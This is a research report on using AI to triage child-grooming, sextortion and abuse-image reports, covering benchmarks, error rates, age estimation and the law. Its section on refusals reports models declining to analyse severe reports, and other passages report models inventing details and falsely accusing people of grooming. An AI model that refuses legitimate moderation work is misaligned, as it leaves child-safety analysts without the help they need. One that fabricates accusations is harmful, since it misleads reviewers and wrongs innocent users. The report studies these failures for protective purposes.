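In *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025), researchers at Uppsala University fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and compared it with an older technique, the support vector machine. The Llama model identified predatory authors with an F1 of 0.99. When the researchers sorted chats by the predator's tone, they found that grooming was easier to detect in positive chats, while negative ones were harder to tell apart from ordinary conversations. If this carries over to sextortion, where threats replace flattery, sextortion may be harder to detect, but the dataset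 was not designed to test that.

Identifying the tactics inside a chat is harder. In *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023), two forensic psychologists spent more than 600 hours labelling 6,771 messages from offenders in 24 Perverted Justice chats for 11 tactics, including building rapport, testing boundaries and stressing secrecy. A language model trained on these labels did not match the experts, and it did worst on rare tactics. An expert then checked the passages the model picked out and could reject the wrong ones. This raised precision to the level of manual coding, but not recall, because the expert did not see the passages the model had missed.

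### Adults who play children

Ringenberg and colleagues tested whether decoy chats are a fair substitute for real ones. They compared 20 chats between offenders and real children, obtained from American police agencies, with 20 in which officers posed as children and 20 from Perverted Justice. All the offenders had been convicted. The share of chats in which each subject came up differed widely between the three sets.

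| | Real children | Police decoys | Volunteer decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in lines | 523 | 257 | 1,425 |
| Age difference | 35% | 90% | 95% |
| Compliments | 65% | 83% | 100% |
| Sexual history | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Phone calls | 55% | 25% | 75% |

The difference in how often age comes up matters most for triage. Decoys need evidence that the offender knew he was talking to a child, so they make sure to mention age. Real victims often already knew the offender, so neither side had reason to mention it. A model trained on decoy chats may learn to rely on a discussion of age, which is missing from about two thirds of the real chats in this sample.

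Decoys also invented excuses to avoid a meeting and asked offenders to explain innuendo, which the researchers did not see real children do. Real children ended uncomfortable conversations sooner and more firmly. Earlier psychological research also suggests that stings catch a different sort of offender, so the data are unrepresentative of both children and offenders. Twenty chats per group is a small sample, and one person labelled most of them, but the differences in the table are large and consistent with that earlier research.

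Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) warn in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* that detectors built on language models still depend on these decoy chats and on surface features of the text. Synthetic chats could add variety, but Choi, Fan and Steinebach (2026) note in *SCOPE* that it is hard to tell whether they resemble real grooming conversations. Real examples are scarce even inside companies. According to InfoQ, Roblox's production grooming detector has only 13,000 samples of harmful conversations.

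PAN12 labels conversations by where they came from, so a chat from Omegle counts as harmless even if it contains grooming, and a model that flags the grooming is marked wrong. Researchers usually drop conversations that don't have exactly two people or in which either person sent fewer than seven messages. This removes the short fragments common in real report queues and raises the share of grooming chats, which was 8% in the test set that Nguyen and colleagues used.

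Precision depends on that share. If precision and recall were both 0.98 in that test, the model missed 34 grooming chats and wrongly flagged 34 ordinary ones, or about one in every 590 ordinary chats. If it scanned a million conversations on a service where one in a thousand is grooming, with the same error rates, it would catch 980 real cases and raise about 1,700 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 98% to 37%. The drop would be smaller in a queue of user reports, where real cases are more common.

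### General-purpose models and short extracts

The models described so far were trained for the task on thousands of labelled chats. A triage system built around a policy prompt relies instead on a general-purpose model's existing training. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) tested six such models: ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The study used eight extracts from Perverted Justice chats, some openly sexual, some flirtatious and some less obviously wrong. Its 100 prompts asked the models to spot grooming, advise the child or give general safety advice. Each prompt was run ten times on each model, producing 6,000 answers, of which 1,920 were about spotting grooming.

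They concluded that no model was clearly suitable for preventing online grooming. The commercial models, especially Claude 2, often listed warning signs without reaching a conclusion. That is frustrating for a child who wants advice, but it would do less harm in triage, where a list of warning signs is enough to send a report to a person. The open models were worse. Llama 2 and Mistral found grooming in an extract on one run and no risk on the next, and Mistral once treated the same child's knowledge of a subject as reassuring and then as a sign of vulnerability. Some models also invented details, including the child's name or age, and Llama 2 raised concerns about emojis in chats that had none.

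Prosser and Edwards made the task easier than it would be in practice, because they told the models that one participant was an adult and the other a child. Their eight extracts are also too few to estimate recall.

Their follow-up, *Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024), tested six models on eight real conversations that contained no grooming. Four were innocuous, two between adults and two between children. Two were sexually explicit but consensual chats between adults, and two were explicit chats between minors. Newer models from Google and Anthropic replaced PaLM 2 and Claude 2. In some prompts the researchers asked whether a participant was "at risk", and in others whether the participant was "at risk of online grooming". They scored the answers from +2, for a well-argued finding of no grooming, to −2, for a definite and harmful false accusation. The results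 below are averages of their published scores.

| Model | Innocuous chats, "at risk" | Innocuous chats, "at risk of online grooming" | Explicit chats between minors, "at risk of online grooming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | No answer |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | No answer |
| Llama 2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemini | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.9 |
| Mistral | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.3 |

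Every model did worse on the innocuous chats when the question mentioned grooming. This is a problem for triage because a policy prompt about grooming has to mention it. The models also treated harmless remarks as support for the suspicion. Claude 3 Opus interpreted a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she wanted male approval, and Llama 2 and Mistral interpreted a boy's interest in "stuff" as a reference to drugs.

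Some of the errors would be serious in a CyberTip. Claude 3 Opus sometimes described an explicit chat as abuse of a minor even though the prompt stated that both people were adults. It also named different participants as the offender on different runs of the same chat. The last column of the table needs more caution because one of those chats was between a 17-year-old and a 14-year-old, and a child-safety team might well want to see it whether or not "grooming" is the right word.

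These models are all several generations old, and their successors are much better at reading long texts. The two studies are more useful for showing which errors to test for than for estimating how often current models make them. The second study is easy to repeat, and a provider could run it on its own innocent chats before using a new prompt.

### When a model refuses to answer

If a model refuses to analyse a report, the system has no result to use in routing it. Both versions of ChatGPT failed to return an answer or a reason for the explicit chats between minors in all 80 attempts each. ChatGPT 4 also failed to answer some questions about innocuous conversations between children when the prompt mentioned grooming. In Prosser and Edwards's first study, the commercial models sometimes answered a question about an extract on one run and refused it on another, most often for extracts of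 moderate risk.

Models probably refuse these reports because their safeguards react to sexual text about children without distinguishing requests to analyse it from requests to produce it. They then refuse the most severe reports most often. A model built for moderation, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, should refuse less often, but a provider has to measure refusal rates on its own material, separately for each level of severity. Software should treat a refusal as an abstention and send the report to a person.

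*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 500 single-turn prompts in English. Some imitate a child in distress or attached to a chatbot, and others imitate someone who wants help to manipulate, trace or blackmail a child. A panel of three language models, calibrated against the judgements of parents and clinicians, decided whether each response was acceptable. The failure rate was 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed on 47% of the prompts in one of the two grooming categories. The judgements are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of parents agreed on only 78% of the responses that both rated.

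CAREBench tests whether a model declines or redirects risky requests, not whether it can find grooming in a conversation between two other people. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that a program which answered everything with the same one-line refusal was acceptable 99.9% of the time, though it would be worthless as a first-line reviewer. A provider choosing a triage model could easily mistake a high CAREBench ranking for skill at detecting grooming. Another dataset, YAIR, does test detection, using labelled snippets that cover 78 types of risk to young people, but Krishna-Kumar and colleagues list it as unreleased.

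### Tests on real conversations

The largest recent test on real chats used messages from Roblox. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded public chat in four popular games and extracted about two million messages from 105,214 users. They labelled 2,000 blocks of 50 messages by hand and used them to compare four models that they ran on their own computers. The best was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

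They then ran that model on the whole collection, and it flagged 7,254 of 38,856 blocks as unsafe, nearly one in five. "Unsafe" covered bullying, violence, self-harm and the sharing of personal details as well as grooming. The researchers read flagged blocks until they stopped finding new kinds of problem, and found grooming that had passed Roblox's filter. Roblox's moderation caught isolated explicit words but did badly with content that became unsafe only over the course of a conversation.

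This is good evidence that a model reading 50 messages at a time can find things that a filter on single messages misses, but it is weaker evidence about grooming. As Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, their method can overlook subtle or rare kinds of harm, because nobody read most of the blocks that the model passed as safe. Each block also mixes messages from everyone on a server of up to 48 players, and a relationship that develops over weeks would be spread across many blocks. Roblox gives a similar reason for having Sentinel look at a longer history.

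Private messages are harder to obtain, but 26 teenagers aged 12 to 18 donated 80,053 of theirs from Instagram for one study. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) reports that a classifier based on a language model beat two older classifiers on these messages. The classifier looked for harassment, not grooming, but the study tested a model on the way teenagers actually write to each other, which none of the decoy research can do.

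Police hold the most relevant chats, and one British trial has used them. Swansea University's DRAGON-Spotter marks groomers' tactics in chat logs from seized devices, and the university lists triage and ranking cases among the tool's uses. According to the Police STAR Fund, which funds police research in the UK, West Mercia Police ran the tool with Mistral 7B on operational data and processed more than 28,000 messages in ten hours. At that speed, a chat of 2,050 messages would take about 44 minutes. The fund's summary does not include recall or precision figures, and the team's bid for further funding failed.

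Police Science magazine describes a test of frontier models on a different kind of case, using anonymised messages from phones that police had seized in drug investigations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 had to separate real references to drugs from metaphorical uses of the same words. GPT-4o had the highest recall, while a system that combined the three models had very high precision. For triage, GPT-4o alone might have been the better choice, because a missed case usually does more harm than an unnecessary review.

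No one appears to have published the accuracy of a frontier model on grooming chats held by police or on real CyberTips. For sextortion, there doesn't seem to be even a public dataset of conversations, real or staged. CAREBench has a sextortion category, in which Claude Fable 5 failed on 10% of the prompts, but those prompts are single requests to a chatbot rather than conversations. A provider that uses a language model to rank sextortion reports is therefore relying on private tests or no tests.

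### Slang and other languages

The decoy chats are old as well as staged. The 24 that Cook and colleagues used date from 2003 to 2016 and come from services such as MySpace and Yahoo Instant Messenger, where strangers opened with "asl", a request for age, sex and location. The Uppsala researchers warn that groomers' language and tactics have probably changed since. Training a model only on these chats gives it no examples of current slang, and broader training may cover the words but not how a particular group of 14-year-olds uses them.

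Coded writing makes this worse. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) found that existing models represented the text of sex advertisements poorly because it is full of emojis, bad grammar and deliberate disguise. The researchers had more than 240 million advertisements to build better models with, but nobody has a comparable collection of grooming chats. One of the three CAREBench prompts that every model failed was a grooming request presented as a translation of teenage slang.

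PAN12 is largely English and CAREBench entirely so, although most of NCMEC's reports concern users outside the United States. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on detecting abusive language in Urdu YouTube comments. It reached an F1 of about 96% on comments in Urdu script and 99% on those in Roman letters, though exactly half the comments in the larger set were abusive. The result suggests that a mostly English model can learn to recognise insults in Urdu from a few thousand examples. Grooming depends much more than insults do on politeness, hints about age and what counts as normal between an older and a younger person, all of which differ between cultures.

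An industry project has tried to close the gap for Korean by translating English training data. According to Tech Coalition's *Breaking language barriers in online safety*, the project's staff labelled 50,000 English conversations, and a member company translated them with its own software to train a Korean classifier. The builders had trouble capturing cultural nuances and needed large amounts of test data. They call the early results promising for both short and long conversations but have published no scores. The translated conversations keep the habits of the English speakers who wrote them, so the classifier still needs to be tested on chats that Korean teenagers wrote.

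## How images and video are judged when no fingerprint matches

Hash matching handles the easiest images to judge, those that people have already judged. Providers sent NCMEC 21.2 million unique files in 2025 (48% of the images and 28% of the videos), about 6.6 million more than its analysts labelled that year. Some of the unique files match hashes from earlier years and NCMEC may not open others, so the difference isn't a count of unseen abuse.

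Some files without a match are new material. Others are copies altered so much that their hashes no longer resemble the originals'. Children took some of the images themselves, for a partner their own age or under pressure from an offender, and AI tools generated or manipulated others.

When an image or video matches no known fingerprint, a reviewer has to judge whether it is sexual, whether the person is under 18, whether the child is real, and whether the abuse is still going on. Software recognises sexual content fairly well but is unreliable at judging teenagers' ages. There is little published evidence on how well it makes the other two judgements.

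### Sexual content

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) tested classifiers on 7,688 images that the public had reported to the Polish hotline NASK-Dyżurnet. The images showed sexual activity, sexual posing or neither. Only hotline staff could look at them, so the researchers ran their programs on an isolated server and saw summary results. The best classifier was right 90.17% of the time about whether an image was sexually explicit.

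Nearly half of the neutral images in the test contained nudity or mild erotica, which made them hard to tell from explicit ones. But 64% of all the images were explicit, a far higher share than in ordinary uploads, which made the test easier. Judging by its scores, an earlier version that was almost as accurate missed about 11% of explicit images and wrongly flagged about 9% of neutral ones. A classifier with those error rates could help a hotline order its queue but would be unusable for scanning every photograph on a social network.

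The researchers could examine the classifier's mistakes on a public collection of everyday photographs. It tended to flag people with food near their mouths, scenes with a bed, and some close-ups of hands. Training it on more everyday photographs helped, but adding only adult pornography made it less accurate on the hotline's images. This suggests that adult pornography is a poor substitute for the real material, which few organisations may lawfully use for training. Only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys. Since financial sextortion often targets teenage boys, a provider would need to measure recall for them separately.

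Many frames from the pornographic videos in Gutfeter and colleagues' dataset weren't explicit by their definition, so software that reviews video has to check many frames and act on the most suspicious ones. Each extra frame is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per frame and errors were independent, software that checked 100 frames per video would flag 63% of innocent videos. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a rate measured on single images is still a poor guide to the rate for whole videos.

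An image-reading language model could also weigh the caption or the surrounding chat, but only a few authorised organisations can check how well it does this. No standard CSAM test set exists because researchers cannot legally access the images (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). A general-purpose model may also refuse to assess such an image, as some refuse sexual text about children.

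### Apparent age

Gutfeter and colleagues used a separate model for age. Their system labels an image as CSAM only if one model classifies it as explicit and the other detects a minor, so a false negative from either model causes the system to miss the image.

Age estimation is weakest near 18 because an error of a few years can cause a 17-year-old to be judged an adult, while the same error would not change the judgment that a six-year-old is a child. The table below shows this for a hypothetical estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, so that it is wrong by 3.2 years on average.

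| True age | Chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of 18 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 14 | 16% |
| 17 | 40% |
| 19 | 40% |
| 21 | 23% |
| 25 | 4% |

A provider could treat everyone with an estimated age below 25 as a possible child. This would miss 2% of 17-year-olds but flag 84% of 21-year-olds.

Real estimators may do worse with teenagers than this example suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), a research review, reports that accuracy drops sharply in adolescence and that models trained mostly on adults estimate children's ages poorly. *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning* (2019), a study aimed at abuse investigations, attributes poor performance to a lack of images of minors with reliable age labels.

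*Are you eligible?* (2018) tested software that sorts faces into adults and minors. In one set of results, the software classed 9.35% of minors as adults and 6.48% of adults as minors. If minors appeared in 1% of a million explicit images, software with those error rates would catch 9,065 of them, miss 935 and wrongly flag about 64,000 adults, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. The software also mistook women for minors much more often than it did men, so lawful images of young women would make up a large share of the false alarms.

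Tests of newer models don't necessarily use more useful measures. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision, all now old, on guessing ages from faces without special training. Its measures include the average error and the share of guesses within five years of the true age, which counts a guess of 21 for a 17-year-old as correct. For child protection, the more relevant figure is the false-adult rate, the share of minors that a model places above the age limit.

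A provider also can't assume that the age estimator that ranks first on a public benchmark will do best on blurry phone pictures. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) found that differences between specialised methods were negligible compared with the effects of image resolution, how the software aligned and cropped the face, and the amount of training data.

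Many benchmarks also contain only faces, although the law still applies when a child's face isn't visible. Some estimators use the body as well. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) offers test images without visible faces, as well as drawings. It also includes captions, because platforms and police often have text to go with a picture. That text may be the best evidence in a borderline case. A language model can find a birth date in the account records or a message about school, which can establish age when a face can't.

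### Real or generated

Investigators need to know whether an image is real because a new photograph may show a child who is still being abused, whereas an entirely synthetic image may show no real person. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that the time investigators spend telling the two apart delays help for children in continuing or imminent danger.

AI-generated images can still have real victims. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Offenders also use fake images for sextortion, sometimes after a child has refused to send a real one. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI to make the blackmail material.

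Sorting images into "real" and "generated" also leaves out the hardest cases, such as photographs of real abuse edited with AI. Kale and colleagues warn that such edits make it difficult to tell active abuse from a deepfake or old images of a rescued child. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

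Some generators add a mark that software can read. Amazon's own image models, for example, add an invisible watermark and a record of the file's origin. A watermark is good evidence that an AI tool produced the file, but the tool may have edited a real image. A missing mark proves very little, because many images come from tools that don't add one.

If a picture has no mark, the question is whether it shows a real person. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, treat this as an open problem. They describe a study of six face-recognition systems trained on synthetic faces. The study found that some of these faces closely matched real people in the generators' training data, but the people who checked the matches disagreed about some, and others contained no visible face. Mai and colleagues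 also note that no guidance specifies how close a likeness has to be.

Whether an image shows a real child can decide whether there is a crime. In England and Wales, the law on indecent photographs of children also covers photorealistic generated images. American law is narrower because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated material in which no real child appears, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law.

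### When a model calls a real child's image generated

Suppose a stepfather photographs a girl he is abusing, uploads the picture to a private account, and a classifier labels it "generated". The report is no longer treated as urgent, an American officer may doubt that possessing the image is a crime, and nobody uses the background to work out where the girl lives. The mistake may also affect later reports, because NCMEC's systems recognise files that its analysts have labelled. If an analyst accepts the classifier's label, later copies could arrive with the same wrong label attached.

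Even a fairly accurate classifier would often label images of real children as generated. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new images show real children and 100 are generated. A classifier that recognises 90% of the generated images and wrongly calls 5% of the real ones generated would label 135 images "generated", and 45 of them would show real children. The opposite mistake takes time from real cases by sending investigators after a child who doesn't exist, but a person looking closely may correct it. A real image labelled "generated" is less likely to be corrected once the system has moved the report down the queue, because few people look closely at it there.

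It seems unwise to let a "generated" label lower a report's priority before a person has confirmed it. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) classes an image as realistic if an observer can't distinguish the person in it from a real human being, whatever produced it. A sensible default for a triage system would likewise be to treat an image as showing a real child until someone has good evidence that it doesn't.

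Providers often leave AI-generated files unlabelled. The CyberTip form has let them mark a file as AI-generated since October 2023. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 as AI-generated. An unmarked file in a CyberTip could easily be AI-generated, and police who rely on providers' labels will spend time trying to identify the children in some of these images.

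### Signs of continuing abuse

No classifier score directly measures whether a child is in danger now. An image that matches nothing on file is only a weak warning sign, because it may be an old picture that nobody had reported before. NCMEC analysts' labels describe how severe the abuse is and how vulnerable the child is, but they don't establish when the picture was taken.

Better evidence of whether abuse is continuing comes from the setting and from information around the file, such as the upload date, the account's other images and what the user wrote. Language models that read images can describe a room, read a sign or translate a caption, so they could collect these clues for an analyst. No one appears to have published a test of whether they can identify continuing abuse. Such a test would need the outcomes of police investigations, since the picture alone doesn't show whether the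 abuse has stopped. AI editing makes the task harder because it can erase the details investigators use to identify children and places, as *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon's reports about its AI training data are the clearest example of large-scale detection that gave police almost nothing to work with. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items for known CSAM before using them to train its models. It removed the 1,098,047 items it flagged and filed a CyberTip for each.

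Amazon's scan used hash matching with a threshold that the company told Bloomberg was deliberately "over-inclusive", The Star reported in *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon (2026) later told Senator Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of the flagged items. It retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, about 5% of NCMEC's 2025 total.

If "billions" means at least two billion, the scan wrongly flagged at most about one item in 1,800. But real cases were so rare that only 0.4% of its flags were correct. Tools for finding new material face the same problem, and their error rates are higher because they can't match items against files that people have already judged.

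Better precision alone wouldn't have made the reports useful. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's explanation that they contained neither the files nor their hashes. They also didn't identify a source or user. Even the 4,376 confirmed images came from the public web and matched known material, so the person who posted them may have had no contact with the child. The most useful step in such cases is often to have the host remove the image. Removal takes 2.6 days on average when NCMEC sends a notice, but NCMEC needs a web address to do so.

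Amazon has since given NCMEC the addresses it had for the confirmed images. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that Amazon's CyberTips now include source addresses, file names and the files themselves. A first-line reviewer could have caught the original problem without image recognition, by checking whether a report contained anything that could lead to a person, a place or a web page.

### Counting reports that involve AI

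Amazon's reports also distorted the public picture of AI-generated abuse. NCMEC (2025) announced that reports related to generative AI had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Many readers took this as a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a box on the CyberTip form labelled "Generative AI", which providers ticked for anything from a synthetic image to a real one found in training data. She calculates that at least 78% of the reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. Kale and colleagues (2026) still describe the figure as reports of AI-generated material.

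The total for 2025 was 1.5 million with Amazon's reports and just over 400,000 without them, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC breaks down the 400,000 as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
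| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI's role unknown | More than 200,000 |

Only the second row, about 2% of the total, clearly consists of reports of people making or holding AI-generated material. NCMEC's annual report combines the second, third and fourth rows and describes these 182,000 as offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate it. That description may not fit all of the fourth row, which could include users who uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool. Half of the reports don't contain enough information to show what AI had to do with them.

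Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. This is firmer evidence of growth because a person has judged every image, though the count still depends on what the hotline finds and how hard it looks. Report Remove, a British service that helps children block explicit images of themselves, had by early October received more reports of faked or manipulated images than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

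## Legal limits on training and test data

Researchers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, having people label them, training on most of them, testing on the rest and publishing the test set so that others can check the result. In the United States, doing this with CSAM involves several crimes. Collecting the images is receipt and possession, training on them requires a working copy, and publishing the test set is distribution. Chats between offenders and children are mostly legal to hold, but privacy and confidentiality rules keep them with the provider, NCMEC or the police. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on decoy chats, adult pornography and isolated servers whose contents they cannot see.

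Kale and colleagues call the restrictions on CSAM ethical and necessary, and few people in the field want to abolish them. The disputes are about narrow exceptions and how much researchers can learn from substitute data.

### Possession under American law

Section 2252A of title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who "knowingly possesses, or knowingly accesses with intent to view" child pornography, the federal term for CSAM. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if an image shows a child under 12. Distribution carries at least five. The section has no exception for research or software testing. It does provide a defence for a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This could cover a researcher who finds two illegal files in a scraped dataset, but not one who needs 20,000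 files.

The definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so training on a compressed or encrypted abuse image still counts as training on an abuse image. A cryptographic hash falls outside the definition because nobody can rebuild the image from it.

Written chats fall outside section 2252A because they are not visual depictions, although obscenity law can cover writing. Other laws restrict researchers' access to them. The Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving outsiders the contents of users' messages, except in listed cases such as a report to NCMEC or a participant's consent. Section 2258A, which creates the duty to report, also limits who can receive CyberTip information from the police, and university researchers are not on the list. Children's privacy laws impose other duties. The most practical way to get chats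 is by consent, which is how researchers obtained teenagers' Instagram messages for the harassment study. Victims of grooming could also donate their chats, but those willing to do so may not be typical of all victims.

### What a provider may do with reported material

A provider that finds CSAM on its service has to hold it for a while in order to report it. Section 2258B therefore bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from reporting and preserving the material. The provider loses this protection if it acts maliciously, recklessly, or for a purpose unrelated to those duties. It must also give as few employees as possible access to the images and destroy them if the police ask.

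The REPORT Act's one-year retention period helps investigators more than engineers. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who studied CyberTips with Grossman, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that it should have a measurable effect on investigators' cases. But Section 2258A requires providers to store preserved material securely and to limit employees' access to what is "necessary to comply" with the preservation rules, and training a classifier is not necessary for that.

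The REPORT Act also lets a provider keep the contents of a report beyond the year for the purpose of "reducing the proliferation of online child sexual exploitation". The provision doesn't mention training. A lawyer could argue that building a better detector serves this purpose, but a cautious company would probably want clearer permission before training on the material. According to Kale and colleagues, developers generally cannot train on CSAM, though in certain cases they may be able to extract numerical summaries of images found on their own services.

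Under Section 2258C, NCMEC may share hashes and other technical details from CyberTips with providers for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of helping them stop exploitation, but it may not share the images. It therefore cannot send the millions of files its analysts label each year to the companies whose classifiers would benefit most.

Congress has been widening immunity one task at a time. The REPORT Act protected NCMEC's vendors. The later Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, and it has been held at the House desk since the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. The bill could help police who lack the hardware to process seized files, but protection for storing files doesn't obviously extend to training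 a model on them.

### Britain and the European Union

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession an offence. Courts treat downloading a file as making a copy. Someone charged with possession can argue that they had a "legitimate reason", which may include genuine research. That defence doesn't cover making, so a researcher who copied files to train a model would need a separate exception for copies that are necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A detector for police use might qualify, but relying on this exception without an agreement with the police would be very risky.

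In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The government also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The bill was still in the House of Lords at the end of 2025. Even if it passed, developers would be protected only if ministers had authorised them.

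The main EU law on CSAM is a 2011 directive that requires member states to punish its possession, production and distribution "without right". The preamble leaves them room to allow defences for scientific purposes and for authorities investigating crime, so the exceptions vary from country to country. Germany's criminal code exempts work that exclusively serves a state task, an agreement with a competent state body or a professional duty. A German university with such an agreement might lawfully do research that an American university could not do on its own premises. For chats, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data and sets stricter rules for data on criminal offences.

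### Holding, training, prompting and generating

"Using CSAM to test AI" can mean that a company holds real material, trains a model on it, prompts a model to see whether it will produce an illegal image, or generates synthetic images to use as examples. Kale and colleagues summarise American law on three of these activities as follows.

| | AI developers and providers | Hotlines such as NCMEC | Police |
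|---|---|---|---|
| Hold real CSAM | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Train on it | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | Yes |

No federal statute specifically mentions training a model on child sexual abuse material. Such training is illegal for most people because it involves possessing the material, but this leaves the legal status of the finished model unclear. A classifier that produces only a score is unlikely to count as a "visual depiction", but a generator that can reproduce its training images might, since its weights could be data "capable of conversion into a visual image". This is an inference from the statutory definition, not a settled rule.

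The law is less clear on testing a model by prompting it. A prompt is only text, but attempting to produce CSAM is a crime, and a tester may type exactly what an offender would. If the model's safeguards fail, the tester has also produced an illegal image. In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, OpenAI asks states to make clear that deliberate attempts are crimes even when safeguards block the result. It also asks for legal protection for good-faith testers, who would otherwise face more legal risk under the clearer law. Testing whether a language model recognises grooming in a written chat raises none of these problems, because no image is involved.

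The law on synthetic images is less uniform than the table suggests, because purely synthetic images can be protected speech. Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) notes that faked pornographic images of real teenage girls have no such protection. A separate federal law, section 1466A, covers images of fictional children only if they are obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a Wisconsin prosecution under this section in which the court allowed a charge of producing such images with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The August 2026 appeals ruling protects possession of purely synthetic images, but a company would have to produce thousands of them and could not be sure that none resembled a real child. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate has passed, would apply the same penalties to AI-generated material as to other CSAM, according to Senator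 Cornyn's announcement of its passage.

"Never generate it" is a sensible rule for a lab despite these complications. Synthetic images would also make a doubtful test set, because a detector could do well on them by picking up traces of the generator and still miss a photograph taken with a phone.

Synthetic chats are much easier to make lawfully, but they still carry some legal risk. In Britain it is an offence to possess anything that contains advice or guidance on sexually abusing children. A test set of risky questions probably doesn't break this law, but a file of harmful answers from a model that failed the test might.

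### The proposed safe harbour for testing

Legal risk hinders red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave in order to fix it) for CSAM at mainstream AI companies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Some developers test harmless substitutes instead, and others avoid the subject. The finding comes from 52 interviews about AI-generated CSAM that Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers conducted between mid-2024 and early 2025, which Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes.

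Pfefferkorn proposes a narrow federal law that would protect companies from prosecution for this testing. She told Mithani that it could cover only people a company employs or has under contract. Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but that doesn't protect anyone from federal charges. The Justice Department could issue a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could sign an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not scale.

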